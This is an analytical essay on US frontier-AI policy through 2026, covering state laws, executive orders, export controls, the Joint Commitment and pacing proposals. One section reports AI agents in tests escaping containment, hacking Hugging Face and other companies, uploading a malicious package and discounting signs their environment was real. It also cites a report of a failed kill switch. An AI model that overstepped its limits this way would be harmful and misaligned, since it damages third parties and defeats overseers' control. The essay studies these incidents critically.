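Encode and its allies had learned from the veto of SB 1047. SB 53 relied mostly on transparency and whistleblower protections, and dropped the earlier bill's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. In Sabatier's terms, the groups changed their secondary beliefs but kept their core belief that developers should have legal duties. The compromise gave frontier developers their first binding US safety rules since Trump revoked Biden's reporting requirement, and New York's RAISE Act followed.

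According to Calvin, OpenAI had asked Newsom to waive all of SB 53's requirements for any company that did evaluation work with the federal government. Kwon's word "harmonization" could describe the same request. The request closely resembled the exemption from state rules that OpenAI had asked the White House for in March.

Other organisations tried to persuade Washington with arguments about national security. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published a strategy with Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They compared advanced AI to nuclear weapons and expected rival states to deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the most dangerous projects. They also wanted governments to keep advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists.

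Republican officials could accept much of this without adopting any of Biden's policies. But the more safety groups stressed the threat from China, the harder it became for them to argue that American companies should slow down. Officials could also take the part about weapons and leave out the part about losing control of AI, as Lutnick largely did when he listed the risks CAISI would examine.

The Midas Project organised an open letter with other groups demanding that OpenAI explain its restructuring while the attorneys general of California and Delaware were deciding whether to allow it. The attorneys general allowed the restructuring that October, with conditions on safety oversight. Their legal power over OpenAI's structure let them obtain promises that CAISI had no authority to demand.

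Some groups wanted development to stop. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for an international halt. On 22 October the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, who had worked for Biden.

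The institute had already called for a six-month pause in March 2023, before the White House commitments existed, so the loss of federal access does not explain these demands. In 2023, however, people who found a pause too drastic could point to a government that was building a testing programme and promising regulation. By late 2025 that alternative was much weaker, and a ban had supporters on the populist right who disliked large technology companies.

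### Which groups stayed close to developers?

Safety groups that evaluate models had the strongest practical reason to stay on good terms with developers. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well models can work on their own, needs a company's permission to examine a model before release. It might lose that access if it criticized the company publicly, though staying silent might make its findings less credible. AISI had faced a similar problem with Anthropic and still published its results.

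Americans for Responsible Innovation worked with both the administration and parts of the industry. It shared a leader with Public First Action, the election group that Anthropic funded. Anthropic's money made Public First Action much more powerful, but it also made the group's proposals easier for opponents to dismiss as Anthropic's.

Encode broke with OpenAI but not with developers in general, since both it and Anthropic supported SB 53. Yudkowsky and Soares went much further. In their view, if nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system, a careful company that builds one is nearly as dangerous as a careless one, and Anthropic's support for transparency laws does little to help. They saw the developers' cooperation with Biden as a mistake from the start, because it was based on the assumption that tests and safeguards could make continued development acceptable.

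Sacks and Kwon both suspected that a commercial rival was behind much of the pressure for safety rules. Sacks blamed Anthropic, and Kwon suspected Musk. Public First Action shows that such suspicions can be reasonable, and there is a good case for asking advocacy groups to disclose their large donors. But commercial funding does not explain the movement as a whole well. Encode sponsored SB 1047 in 2024, before Musk's company bid for OpenAI in 2025 and while Anthropic was asking Wiener to cut parts of the bill.

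## Did the partnership return in 2026?

The partnership returned in part. In 2026 the Trump administration asked developers to hand over their most capable models before release, made Anthropic withdraw two models for almost three weeks, and signed a safety pact with six companies. Federal officials now had more influence over releases than AISI ever had. But the pact was narrower than the 2023 commitments and apparently did not require companies to publish anything. Independent researchers had hardly any formal role in the new arrangements. By early December several strict bills were before Congress, but none had passed.

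### Claude Mythos

CAISI continued testing models through 2025, but senior officials paid it little attention until April 2026. That month Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software.

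Readers had some reason to suspect the warning was exaggerated, since it also advertised the product. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws by turning them into working attacks. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better in practice at finding flaws. That is only mildly reassuring, because organisations often leave known flaws unrepaired for months.

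The Action Plan of July 2025 had already warned that the most powerful AI systems might soon pose new risks through cyberattacks. Mythos made that warning urgent, but it did not require the administration to change its beliefs about AI. It was also awkward for officials, because Hegseth had just declared the company with the most worrying model a supply-chain risk.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed his response on 2 June. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) identifies it as Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The process works roughly as follows:

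1. National security agencies develop classified tests of advanced hacking ability, with a classified threshold.
2. The NSA's director decides whether a model meets the threshold. If it does, it becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. Developers that have chosen to take part give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
4. The developer then releases the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, which get it early.

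Like Project Glasswing, the last step gives defenders a head start on attackers. The government's 30 days come before even the trusted partners see the model.

Biden's reporting duty used a public threshold of 10^26 operations, which any developer could check against its own training run. Under Trump's order, a developer cannot work out for itself whether its model is covered. But the new threshold measures what a model can do instead of how much computing power went into it, as Elizabeth Kelly had wanted in 2024. It is probably a better way to identify dangerous models than Biden's, although the classified tests cover only one danger and leave out biological weapons and a model's ability to evade human control.

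The Federation of American Scientists objected that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside experts could catch a mistake. It proposed using federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory as outside assessors, with the agencies keeping the final decision. These centres do not depend on developers' money, but they are less independent of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors, and some of the centres already work for the agencies they would be checking. They could probably correct a technical error, but they might hesitate to contradict a finding that senior officials wanted.

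The federation also wanted NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. Early access to a powerful model is valuable, and no public rule currently determines which companies get it.

Two writers for Just Security, a law and policy site, criticised the order for nearly opposite reasons. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought it laid the basis for a workable system of regulation but failed to make that system mandatory. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, was more worried about official power, arguing that the order rests on broad executive discretion and seeks to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. In ordinary rulemaking, an agency publishes a draft, takes comments and may have to defend the final rule in court. The Commerce Department began this process in 2024 with its proposed reporting rule.

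Both criticisms can be right. A voluntary scheme does nothing about a developer that refuses to join, but it can give officials considerable power over one that needs their goodwill. That June it was unclear why a developer would join. Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* reported doubts about what companies would get in exchange for their models. In its March 2025 offer, OpenAI had asked for protection from liability and from state laws, neither of which Trump could grant by executive order.

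### The export controls of June 2026

Within days companies had a different reason to cooperate. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its new model, GPT-5.6. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare, described the result as a "de facto" licensing system.

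Export controls normally govern what leaves the country. The Commerce Department can, for example, require a licence to sell certain chips or share certain technology abroad. An online model has users in many countries, and its developer may find it hard to tell which are American, so a restriction aimed at foreigners can also cut off Americans.

By June 2026 the government could get a model off the market within days, a power AISI never had. That power came from a law that Congress had not written with frontier models in mind.

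The episode differs a good deal from the licensing that Altman proposed in 2023. A licensing agency set up by Congress would normally have to publish its conditions, decide by a deadline and allow appeals. Without published conditions, outsiders cannot tell whether the Commerce Department acted because of what the two models could do or because of the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. Anthropic received an order, while OpenAI, which was on better terms with the White House, received a request. That difference could also reflect the models, or OpenAI's willingness to agree after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

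Two cases in one summer are weak evidence of a system. Still, a developer planning its next release would have been unwise to assume it could freely decline the government's offer of voluntary testing.

### Models that broke into real companies

Until July, officials had mainly worried about people using models to hack. That month developers began to report that models had broken into real systems during tests, without anyone intending it. OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had escaped a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. At the end of the month Anthropic said that its models had entered the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The company reported a fourth case in September. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered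 outside systems in tests.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains what went wrong in the company's own four cases. Staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up error had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The models saw evidence that their surroundings were real and discounted it. Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly, but found no attempt to conceal what they had done.

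The incidents are partly evidence of careless testing, because people had asked the models to hack something and then set up the test badly. The models were not trying to escape. But a system that continues a task despite signs that it is doing real damage is close to what safety researchers had warned about for years. Similar reports from four developers in a few months also make it harder to blame one engineer's mistake.

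The incidents also made it easier to count loss of human control among the "demonstrable" risks that Lutnick had told CAISI to study. Models had exceeded the limits their makers intended, and had done so on other companies' computers, so no one had to rely on a forecast to show the risk.

On 29 September The New York Times reported that OpenAI employees had raised safety concerns well before the summer's break-ins and that executives had dismissed them, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). If the report is right, the company's experts had the relevant knowledge, and its leaders did not act on it until the damage was public. *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (TechSpot, 2026) links to an earlier TechSpot story reporting that OpenAI had paused training of its most powerful models after one escaped containment and its kill switch failed.

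### An unpublished testing framework

On 3 August a White House official said that the administration had finalised its voluntary tests of hacking ability. Trump had ordered the tests in June, before the break-ins made them more urgent. Altman had visited the White House the week before the announcement to discuss the tests and OpenAI's upcoming models. Rozen reported that the White House had invited Anthropic to a meeting the next day about the tests, and cited a report in The Information that OpenAI and Google were also invited. The official did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results.

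By mid-October the administration had still not published the framework. Conner listed basic unanswered questions, including which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters because AISI had tested models jointly with the British institute. A developer forced to choose between the two governments would presumably choose the US, which could pull its models from sale. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

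There is good reason to keep the test questions secret. A developer that knew them could train a model to do well or badly on them, and an attacker could learn what to try. It is harder to see why the public should not know which kinds of model the framework covers. AISI's public comment period in 2024 let outside researchers point out errors in the government's guidance before the government relied on it.

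### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On 29 September Trump met the leaders of six companies at the White House and signed a short agreement with them. They were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Trump published the text on his social network, Truth Social. The agreement is known as both the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

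Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, gives the fullest account of its terms. A company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks, biology and chemical threats. They should also keep models from hacking or accessing technical systems in unintended ways.
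2. A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The table compares the agreement with the White House commitments of 2023.

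| | Commitments of 2023 | Joint Commitment of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Seven companies in July 2023, eight more that September and Apple in 2024 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI |
| Main duties | Test for dangerous capabilities, share information about risks, protect model weights, help people recognise AI-generated content, study bias and privacy | Monitor capabilities and alignment, prevent unintended hacking, fix the problems found |
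| Outside checks | Red-teaming with help from independent experts | An auditor or evaluator of the company's controls |
| Oversight inside the company | Left to the company | A separate checking team and a board committee |
| Publication | Reports on capabilities, limitations and uses | Apparently none required |
| Independent researchers | Help test models and have incentives to report flaws | No role of their own, though a company could hire them as evaluators |
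| Enforcement | No penalty | No penalty |
| Future law | Promises last until regulation replaces them | Law may eventually make sense |

Microsoft and Amazon were among the seven companies that signed the White House commitments in 2023, but neither signed the 2026 agreement. Microsoft had, however, agreed in May to let CAISI test its models. The new agreement also added xAI, which had not signed the 2023 commitments.

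The inclusion of "alignment", meaning whether a model pursues the aims its developers intend, is a small success for safety researchers, since the Action Plan had left it out of the risks for CAISI to test. The agreement covers training as well as release, which makes sense after a summer in which models did damage before their public launch. But it drops the 2023 provisions on bias, privacy and AI-generated content, which mattered most to the consumer and civil rights groups that had met Harris.

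The layers of control look stricter than anything in the 2023 text, because it did not specify who inside a company should check that it kept its commitments. Their strictness in practice depends largely on the auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, pointed out that the agreement does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that had helped design its controls, give it a narrow question and publicise the favourable result. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from rules on who may do them. But TechSpot, which has no such interest, also noted that companies appear free to choose their evaluators and need not publish the findings.

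An audit of controls also differs from AISI's tests, which examined what a model could do and how easily people could get round its safeguards. An auditor under the new agreement might find that a company's monitoring worked perfectly, even if it showed that the model was dangerous. The company should then fix the problem, but nobody outside the company decides whether it has. In Seoul in 2024, companies had at least promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their own threshold. Mascellino mentions no such promise in describing the 2026 agreement.

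### "Morally binding"

Singh (2026) reports in *Trump, tech executives sign ‘morally binding’ AI document* that Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. He announced no way of enforcing it. He said the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA would deal with people who misuse AI. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, noted that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission. The FTC can act against companies that deceive the public, so it would be the most natural agency to pursue a developer that signed the agreement and ignored it.

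Those present disagreed about what they had signed. Amodei told reporters that the agreement was only "a start", and Zuckerberg used the same words. David Sacks, who was still advising Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu took this to mean that Sacks was treating the job as done. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

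In 2023 the White House and the companies both formally expected legislation to follow. In 2026 two of the chief executives described the promises as a beginning, but the president opposed legislation. The week before the signing, he told the United Nations that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI.

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the commitment as a path towards a standard for self-regulation but noted unanswered questions. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only strong liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race would reduce the harm.

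Trump also said he was considering a committee of perhaps ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". Five days later he announced a Super Intelligence Force. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence leads it and that its members include Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. It is unclear whether this is the committee Trump had in mind. The choice of leader fits the June order, which gave the main decisions to the NSA. Both moved AI policy further from NIST, the measurement agency where AISI had started.

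### Calls to slow down

By the time of the White House meeting, some of the companies' own employees wanted more than audits. On 28 July more than 1,100 people who worked at AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. The signatories wanted governments to have a way to control the speed before they needed it, but did not ask for an immediate stop.

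The letter had many times as many signatures as the June 2024 appeal for whistleblower protection, and its signatories asked for something that could reduce their own employers' growth. They may have had other motives, such as protecting their jobs from automation. But the letter is good evidence that concern about frontier models was shared across companies more than their lobbying was.

In September, Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, backed him. Only months earlier, OpenAI's president and Anthropic had been financing opposite sides in congressional elections. But the agreement that Amodei, Musk, OpenAI and Google signed with Trump that month does not slow development. Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*."

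A developer can sincerely want a rule that slows down every company and still refuse to slow down first. A company that slows down alone loses customers and staff to its rivals, while the danger, if it comes from the technology in general, hardly changes. An executive who doubts that any rule is coming can also endorse a slowdown at little risk, so the September endorsements do not show much about what each executive would accept.

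The companies' financial documents are not much better evidence. In its leaked share prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but companies preparing to sell shares tend to list every risk they can think of, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Altman said that OpenAI would delay its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". A delay could be costly, although Basu noted that the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

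Amodei set out a detailed plan on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wanted Congress to require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the leading laboratories, and let the government block risky training. He also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, so that people had time to examine it first. He still opposed a general pause.

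This proposal went well beyond Anthropic's submission of March 2025, which had asked for compulsory tests only if evidence warranted them. It also went beyond SB 1047, which Amodei had supported with reservations. Unlike with most earlier proposals, the company also accepted some limits on its own work. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and stopped releasing new frontier models for general use until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities.

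A six-week training delay sets back a company in a close race, but it probably has little effect on the wider danger. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the forecasting group AI Futures Project modelled the delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Smaller-scale research at Anthropic continued, and its competitors had not agreed to wait. The estimate supports Amodei's argument for a law because it suggests that one careful company can achieve little alone.

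Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture". He had described Anthropic's support for state laws in much the same way a year earlier. The accusation has some merit, because Anthropic had slowed itself and would gain if its rivals had to slow down too. But a compulsory wait would most restrict whichever company had the strongest model, and Anthropic was a leading candidate. Start-ups that could not afford to train frontier models would hardly be affected. Sacks's objection is stronger against the power to block training, because a government could use that power to favour some companies over others. After June 2026 Anthropic had more reason than most to take that possibility seriously, but it still asked for the government to have this power.

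### OpenAI's capability limits

On the same day, Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the limits would change over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The two men said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

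OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure for such a limit. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. To calculate it, one takes the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next, averages the negative logarithms of these probabilities, and raises e to that average. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. A lower score means better predictions and generally a more capable model.

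Jared Kaplan of Anthropic responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a perplexity limit would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards. That training can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it much better at predicting ordinary text, so a company could stay under the limit while its model became more dangerous.

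Rival companies were debating how to measure a shared limit, the kind of technical problem that AISI's staff and consortium had worked on in 2024, but now they were discussing it mostly with one another. An agreement among competitors to hold back their products could violate antitrust law unless the government approved it. The proposal was also weaker than a statute because a company could leave when the limit became inconvenient.

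### The bills before Congress

Congress had been at an impasse over AI for most of the year. Duball reported that, at the time of the September agreement, House Speaker Mike Johnson said technical progress and the difficulty of reaching consensus had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier report by the House's own AI task force. That describes the difficulty fairly, but technology that changes faster than committees can act could also be a reason to give an expert agency the power to update the rules.

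Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, does this without setting binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company released an advanced model. It comes closest to the licence that Altman requested in 2023 and rejected in 2025.
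- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, a description that fits the break-ins of the summer.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had gone further in September with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development.

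None of these proposals was law on 4 December. The SAFE AI Act had one Republican backer, and Trump opposed new legislation. Any bill that Congress had not passed by early January 2027 would lapse, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed soon afterwards, most of its measures would start 18 months later, in mid-2028 at the earliest.

The bills would still be a useful test of the developers, because none of the three main proposals would override stronger state laws. A company that supported one would accept federal duties on top of the state ones.

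### What came back, and on whose terms

Government access to unreleased models was the part of the partnership that returned most fully, mostly on the government's terms. Five developers had agreements with CAISI by May, and the June order added a separate route through the NSA. Access was still formally voluntary for companies, as it had been under Biden, but Trump's officials had shown in June that they could take a model off the market. The new access served a narrower purpose than AISI's because the order focused on hacking, and the public learned much less from it.

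In 2026, safety researchers' ideas returned to policy more fully than the researchers themselves. The September agreement asks companies to monitor alignment, and by November the heads of two leading developers were publicly discussing limits that only activists and some academics had wanted in 2023. But the order gave outside researchers no defined role comparable to their place in AISI's consortium, and CAISSI had stopped publishing. People concerned with safety had the best chance of influencing frontier policy if they worked for a developer, and OpenAI's reported treatment of its staff's warnings suggests that even this influence could be uncertain.

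Federal law still did not require developers to test frontier models or report the results, so it required less than it had under Biden's reporting duty. States set binding rules instead. California's SB 53 was in force, and New York's RAISE Act was due to take effect in January 2027. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow also filed a class action in San Francisco over the Hugging Face break-in. According to Duball, they alleged that OpenAI had violated California's law against computer fraud and argued that the agent's autonomy was no defence. If a judge agrees, developers will face a penalty for at least one of the failures that the September agreement left them to prevent voluntarily.

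## What best explains the breakdown?

The federal government and most large developers probably changed their positions for different main reasons. The government dropped its reporting requirement and the promise of further regulation, mainly because Americans elected a president who had pledged to cancel Biden's order. Most large developers stopped supporting binding rules, mainly because actual rules looked more expensive than hypothetical ones. The developers changed first. They were already fighting SB 1047 in August 2024, while Biden was still president.

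The two changes are easy to mistake for one because so much happened at once. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025), a policy brief dated 5 February, described Trump's first orders, big technology companies welcoming deregulation, and new Chinese models that rivalled the best American ones. All three came within a few weeks, so we can't tell from their timing alone which mattered most. Evidence from before January 2025 and from other countries is more useful.

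### The change of administration

Trump had been promising to cancel Biden's order since 2023, so no developer needed to ask him to do it. The AI Now Institute, a research group very critical of the technology industry, calls Biden's AI policy "far from coherent" in *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, but still says the Trump administration's attack on regulation "cannot be overstated".

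Some scholars stress the continuity between the Biden and Trump administrations. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) point out that controls on chip exports to China began under Trump in 2020 and that Biden's Commerce Department expanded them four times. Both presidents also wanted American influence over international technical standards and were willing to negotiate with Beijing on a few subjects. Siddiqui and colleagues thought the most notable shift so far was in framing, with Trump's officials avoiding the word "safety".

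Their main study systematically compared 44 American and Chinese documents collected in April 2024, before the policy reversal. The argument about continuity is a short addition based on other sources, written when the new administration had barely started. It has held up fairly well for testing, which continued under a new name, but badly for the reporting duty, because ending that duty changed what developers must do and not only how officials describe the policy.

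AI Now found another kind of continuity in Biden's last months. In October 2024 his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, gave a speech presenting the government as a supporter of frontier companies in the competition with China. The same month, Biden's national security memorandum recast a programme to provide researchers with computing power as a project for national competitiveness. The programme's supporters had originally presented it as a counterweight to the largest companies. A second Democratic administration might therefore also have become friendlier to developers, though it would have had little reason to revoke its own order.

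The election cannot explain the developers' opposition to SB 1047, which came earlier. It also seems unlikely that they were adjusting early to an expected Trump win, because the bill was in California, which Democrats controlled.

### Commercial pressure and the cost of binding rules

Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that regulation was essential, and fifteen months later his company was lobbying against SB 1047. AI Now treats this as proof that the industry's support had been superficial. In 2023, companies risked very little by asking for regulation, because there was no bill with audits and penalties to oppose. By August 2024, SB 1047 included both and could have stopped a company from releasing a model.

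AI Now weakens its case by calling the bill "a minor safety provision". If the bill required almost nothing, it is hard to see why companies fought it so strongly. A better description is that the bill covered few companies but could have been expensive for each of them.

*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) is the best attempt to measure how executives' language changed. It is a critical discourse analysis, a close study of how language reflects and supports power. Pérez-Urbina identified 19 influential executives and investors and analysed 14 essays, opinion pieces and book chapters, two by each of the seven who had written most on the subject. The seven included Altman, Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai and the investor Marc Andreessen.

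Pérez-Urbina labelled sentences that expressed an excessive trust in technology, such as a claim that AI will bring a near-utopian future, and sentences that contradicted it. He counted the more forceful kinds of sentence double and adjusted the totals for the length of the text. Each text's score is the total for trust in technology minus the total against it.

Five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text, and four of those five also became more one-sided. Pichai went from slightly critical in 2020 to strongly enthusiastic in 2025. Altman moved a long way in the same direction between two texts from 2024. Pérez-Urbina suggests several causes:

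- Rapid technical progress made grand predictions more believable.
- Investment in AI passed $100 billion worldwide in 2024.
- Competition with China, and later Trump's support for American leadership, gave executives a reason to call for speed.
- The attention to safety in early 2023 provoked a backlash. Only one of the 19 signed that year's open letter calling for a pause, and some later dismissed such worries openly.

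Thirteen of the 14 texts date from before Trump took office, so most of the change in tone cannot be a response to his policies. Otherwise the study is fairly weak evidence about lobbying. Three of the seven authors are investors, who were never part of the coalition. It uses only two texts per person, and Pérez-Urbina warns that a difference between them may reflect the audience rather than a change of conviction. The scoring also counts proposing a technical fix for a danger as a sign of excessive trust in technology, so a sincere safety researcher who wrote mainly about technical safeguards could score high.

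*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) gives a more specific account of how commercial pressure works. It compares some calls for more evidence before regulating AI with the tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which questioned the science to delay rules. It also warns that AI companies fund or employ many of the researchers who produce the evidence. The comparison is useful but limited, because scientists already had strong evidence of deaths when tobacco companies were disputing the link with cancer, whereas in 2024 the catastrophes that SB 1047 was meant to prevent had not happened.

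Commercial pressure alone doesn't explain why Anthropic and OpenAI split over SB 1047, or why OpenAI asked for compulsory federal tests in 2026, when it had more money at stake than ever. Defenders of this explanation can point out that OpenAI wanted to replace state laws. But commercial pressure could explain both opposing and requesting regulation, so showing that it was the motive takes independent evidence.

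Commercial pressure explains the government's withdrawal even less well. OpenAI had praised Biden's order five months before Trump revoked it. Investors such as Andreessen wanted the order gone, but Trump had already promised to revoke it when they endorsed him.

### Rivalry with China

One reason officials in the new administration usually gave for removing rules was that if American companies slowed down, China might overtake them and gain a military advantage. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it is self-defeating because each country drops safeguards for fear that the other will. Abiri accepts that AI creates security problems but argues that stronger rules would deal with them better than deregulation.

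DeepSeek's R1 made the fear more concrete, and developers with very different views cited it in their March 2025 submissions. But DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the same day Trump revoked Biden's order, so it cannot have caused the revocation. It may have made officials less willing to replace the order.

The argument about China was also much older than R1. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach found that industry witnesses and senators often shared the beliefs that AI would bring enormous benefits, that its development was inevitable, and that American AI would spread American values. At the first hearing, where Altman asked for licences, the Democratic senator Chris Coons was already worried about Chinese AI that reinforced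 Communist Party values. William Dally of Nvidia later urged senators to weigh security concerns against preserving the American lead.

The rivalry with China was already present while the coalition was working well, and Biden's officials had responded to it with both export controls and a reporting requirement. Competition with China made almost everyone's arguments more persuasive, but it did not determine which policies they argued for.

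Fear of China also does not explain some of the administration's later choices well. In the summer of 2025, Trump's officials let Nvidia resume selling the H20 chip to China, which Anthropic had asked them to ban. They argued that Chinese companies would otherwise come to rely on Chinese chips. That may be right, but an administration that was removing rules mainly out of fear of China would probably have been more careful about selling it computing power.

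### "Safety" as a partisan word

Many Republicans first encountered frontier-model testing in an executive order that also dealt with discrimination, and they associated official concern about misinformation with the moderation of conservative speech online. Some Democrats had deliberately linked these subjects. In London in November 2023, Vice President Harris said that existential threats from AI were profound, but that AI was already causing other harms that "to many people, also feel existential". AI Now praised her for this because it thought speculation about future catastrophes was distracting from people already hurt by faulty and biased systems.

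The broad definition was politically damaging. Lutnick complained of "censorship" when he took "safety" out of AISI's name. In April 2025 Senator Ted Cruz announced an investigation of an AI nonprofit for possible misuse of public money. AI Now saw the investigation as part of a Republican campaign against groups that wanted laws like SB 1047.

Partisan association best explains what survived. The administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation and diversity from its guidance but kept tests for biological weapons and cyberattacks. If officials had only wanted to reduce companies' costs, they would have had little reason to edit a voluntary guide.

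This explanation fits two observations less well. First, Lutnick's list of risks also left out loss of human control, which has nothing to do with content moderation. Officials may have thought of everything called "AI safety" as one package, or they may have doubted that the risk was real. Second, it explains little about the developers, who opposed SB 1047 in California, where being associated with Democrats was little disadvantage.

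### Had the developers shaped the agenda all along?

Some scholars think there was little breakdown in 2025, because developers had been steering policy from the start. In their view, the companies accepted the 2023 arrangement because it was mostly voluntary, and accepted Trump's because it required even less of them.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulatory capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, companies know much more than officials, and a few firms hold most of the resources. All three conditions apply to frontier AI. AI Now adds that the American and British institutes developed some of their testing standards with companies such as Anthropic and Scale AI.

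Leach's study of the Senate hearings supports this view, but less firmly than it first appears. Leach counts ten of 16 witnesses as industry representatives but elsewhere gives the number of witnesses as 21. The study also classifies Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, who both wanted strict regulation, as partly from the technology industry. Senators who shared a belief with executives may not have got it from them. Leach quotes the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, doubting that a pause in AI development would happen, and concludes that he was unwilling to consider slowing it. But in September 2023 Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system for advanced models, which is hard to describe as what the industry wanted, even if Altman had once asked for one.

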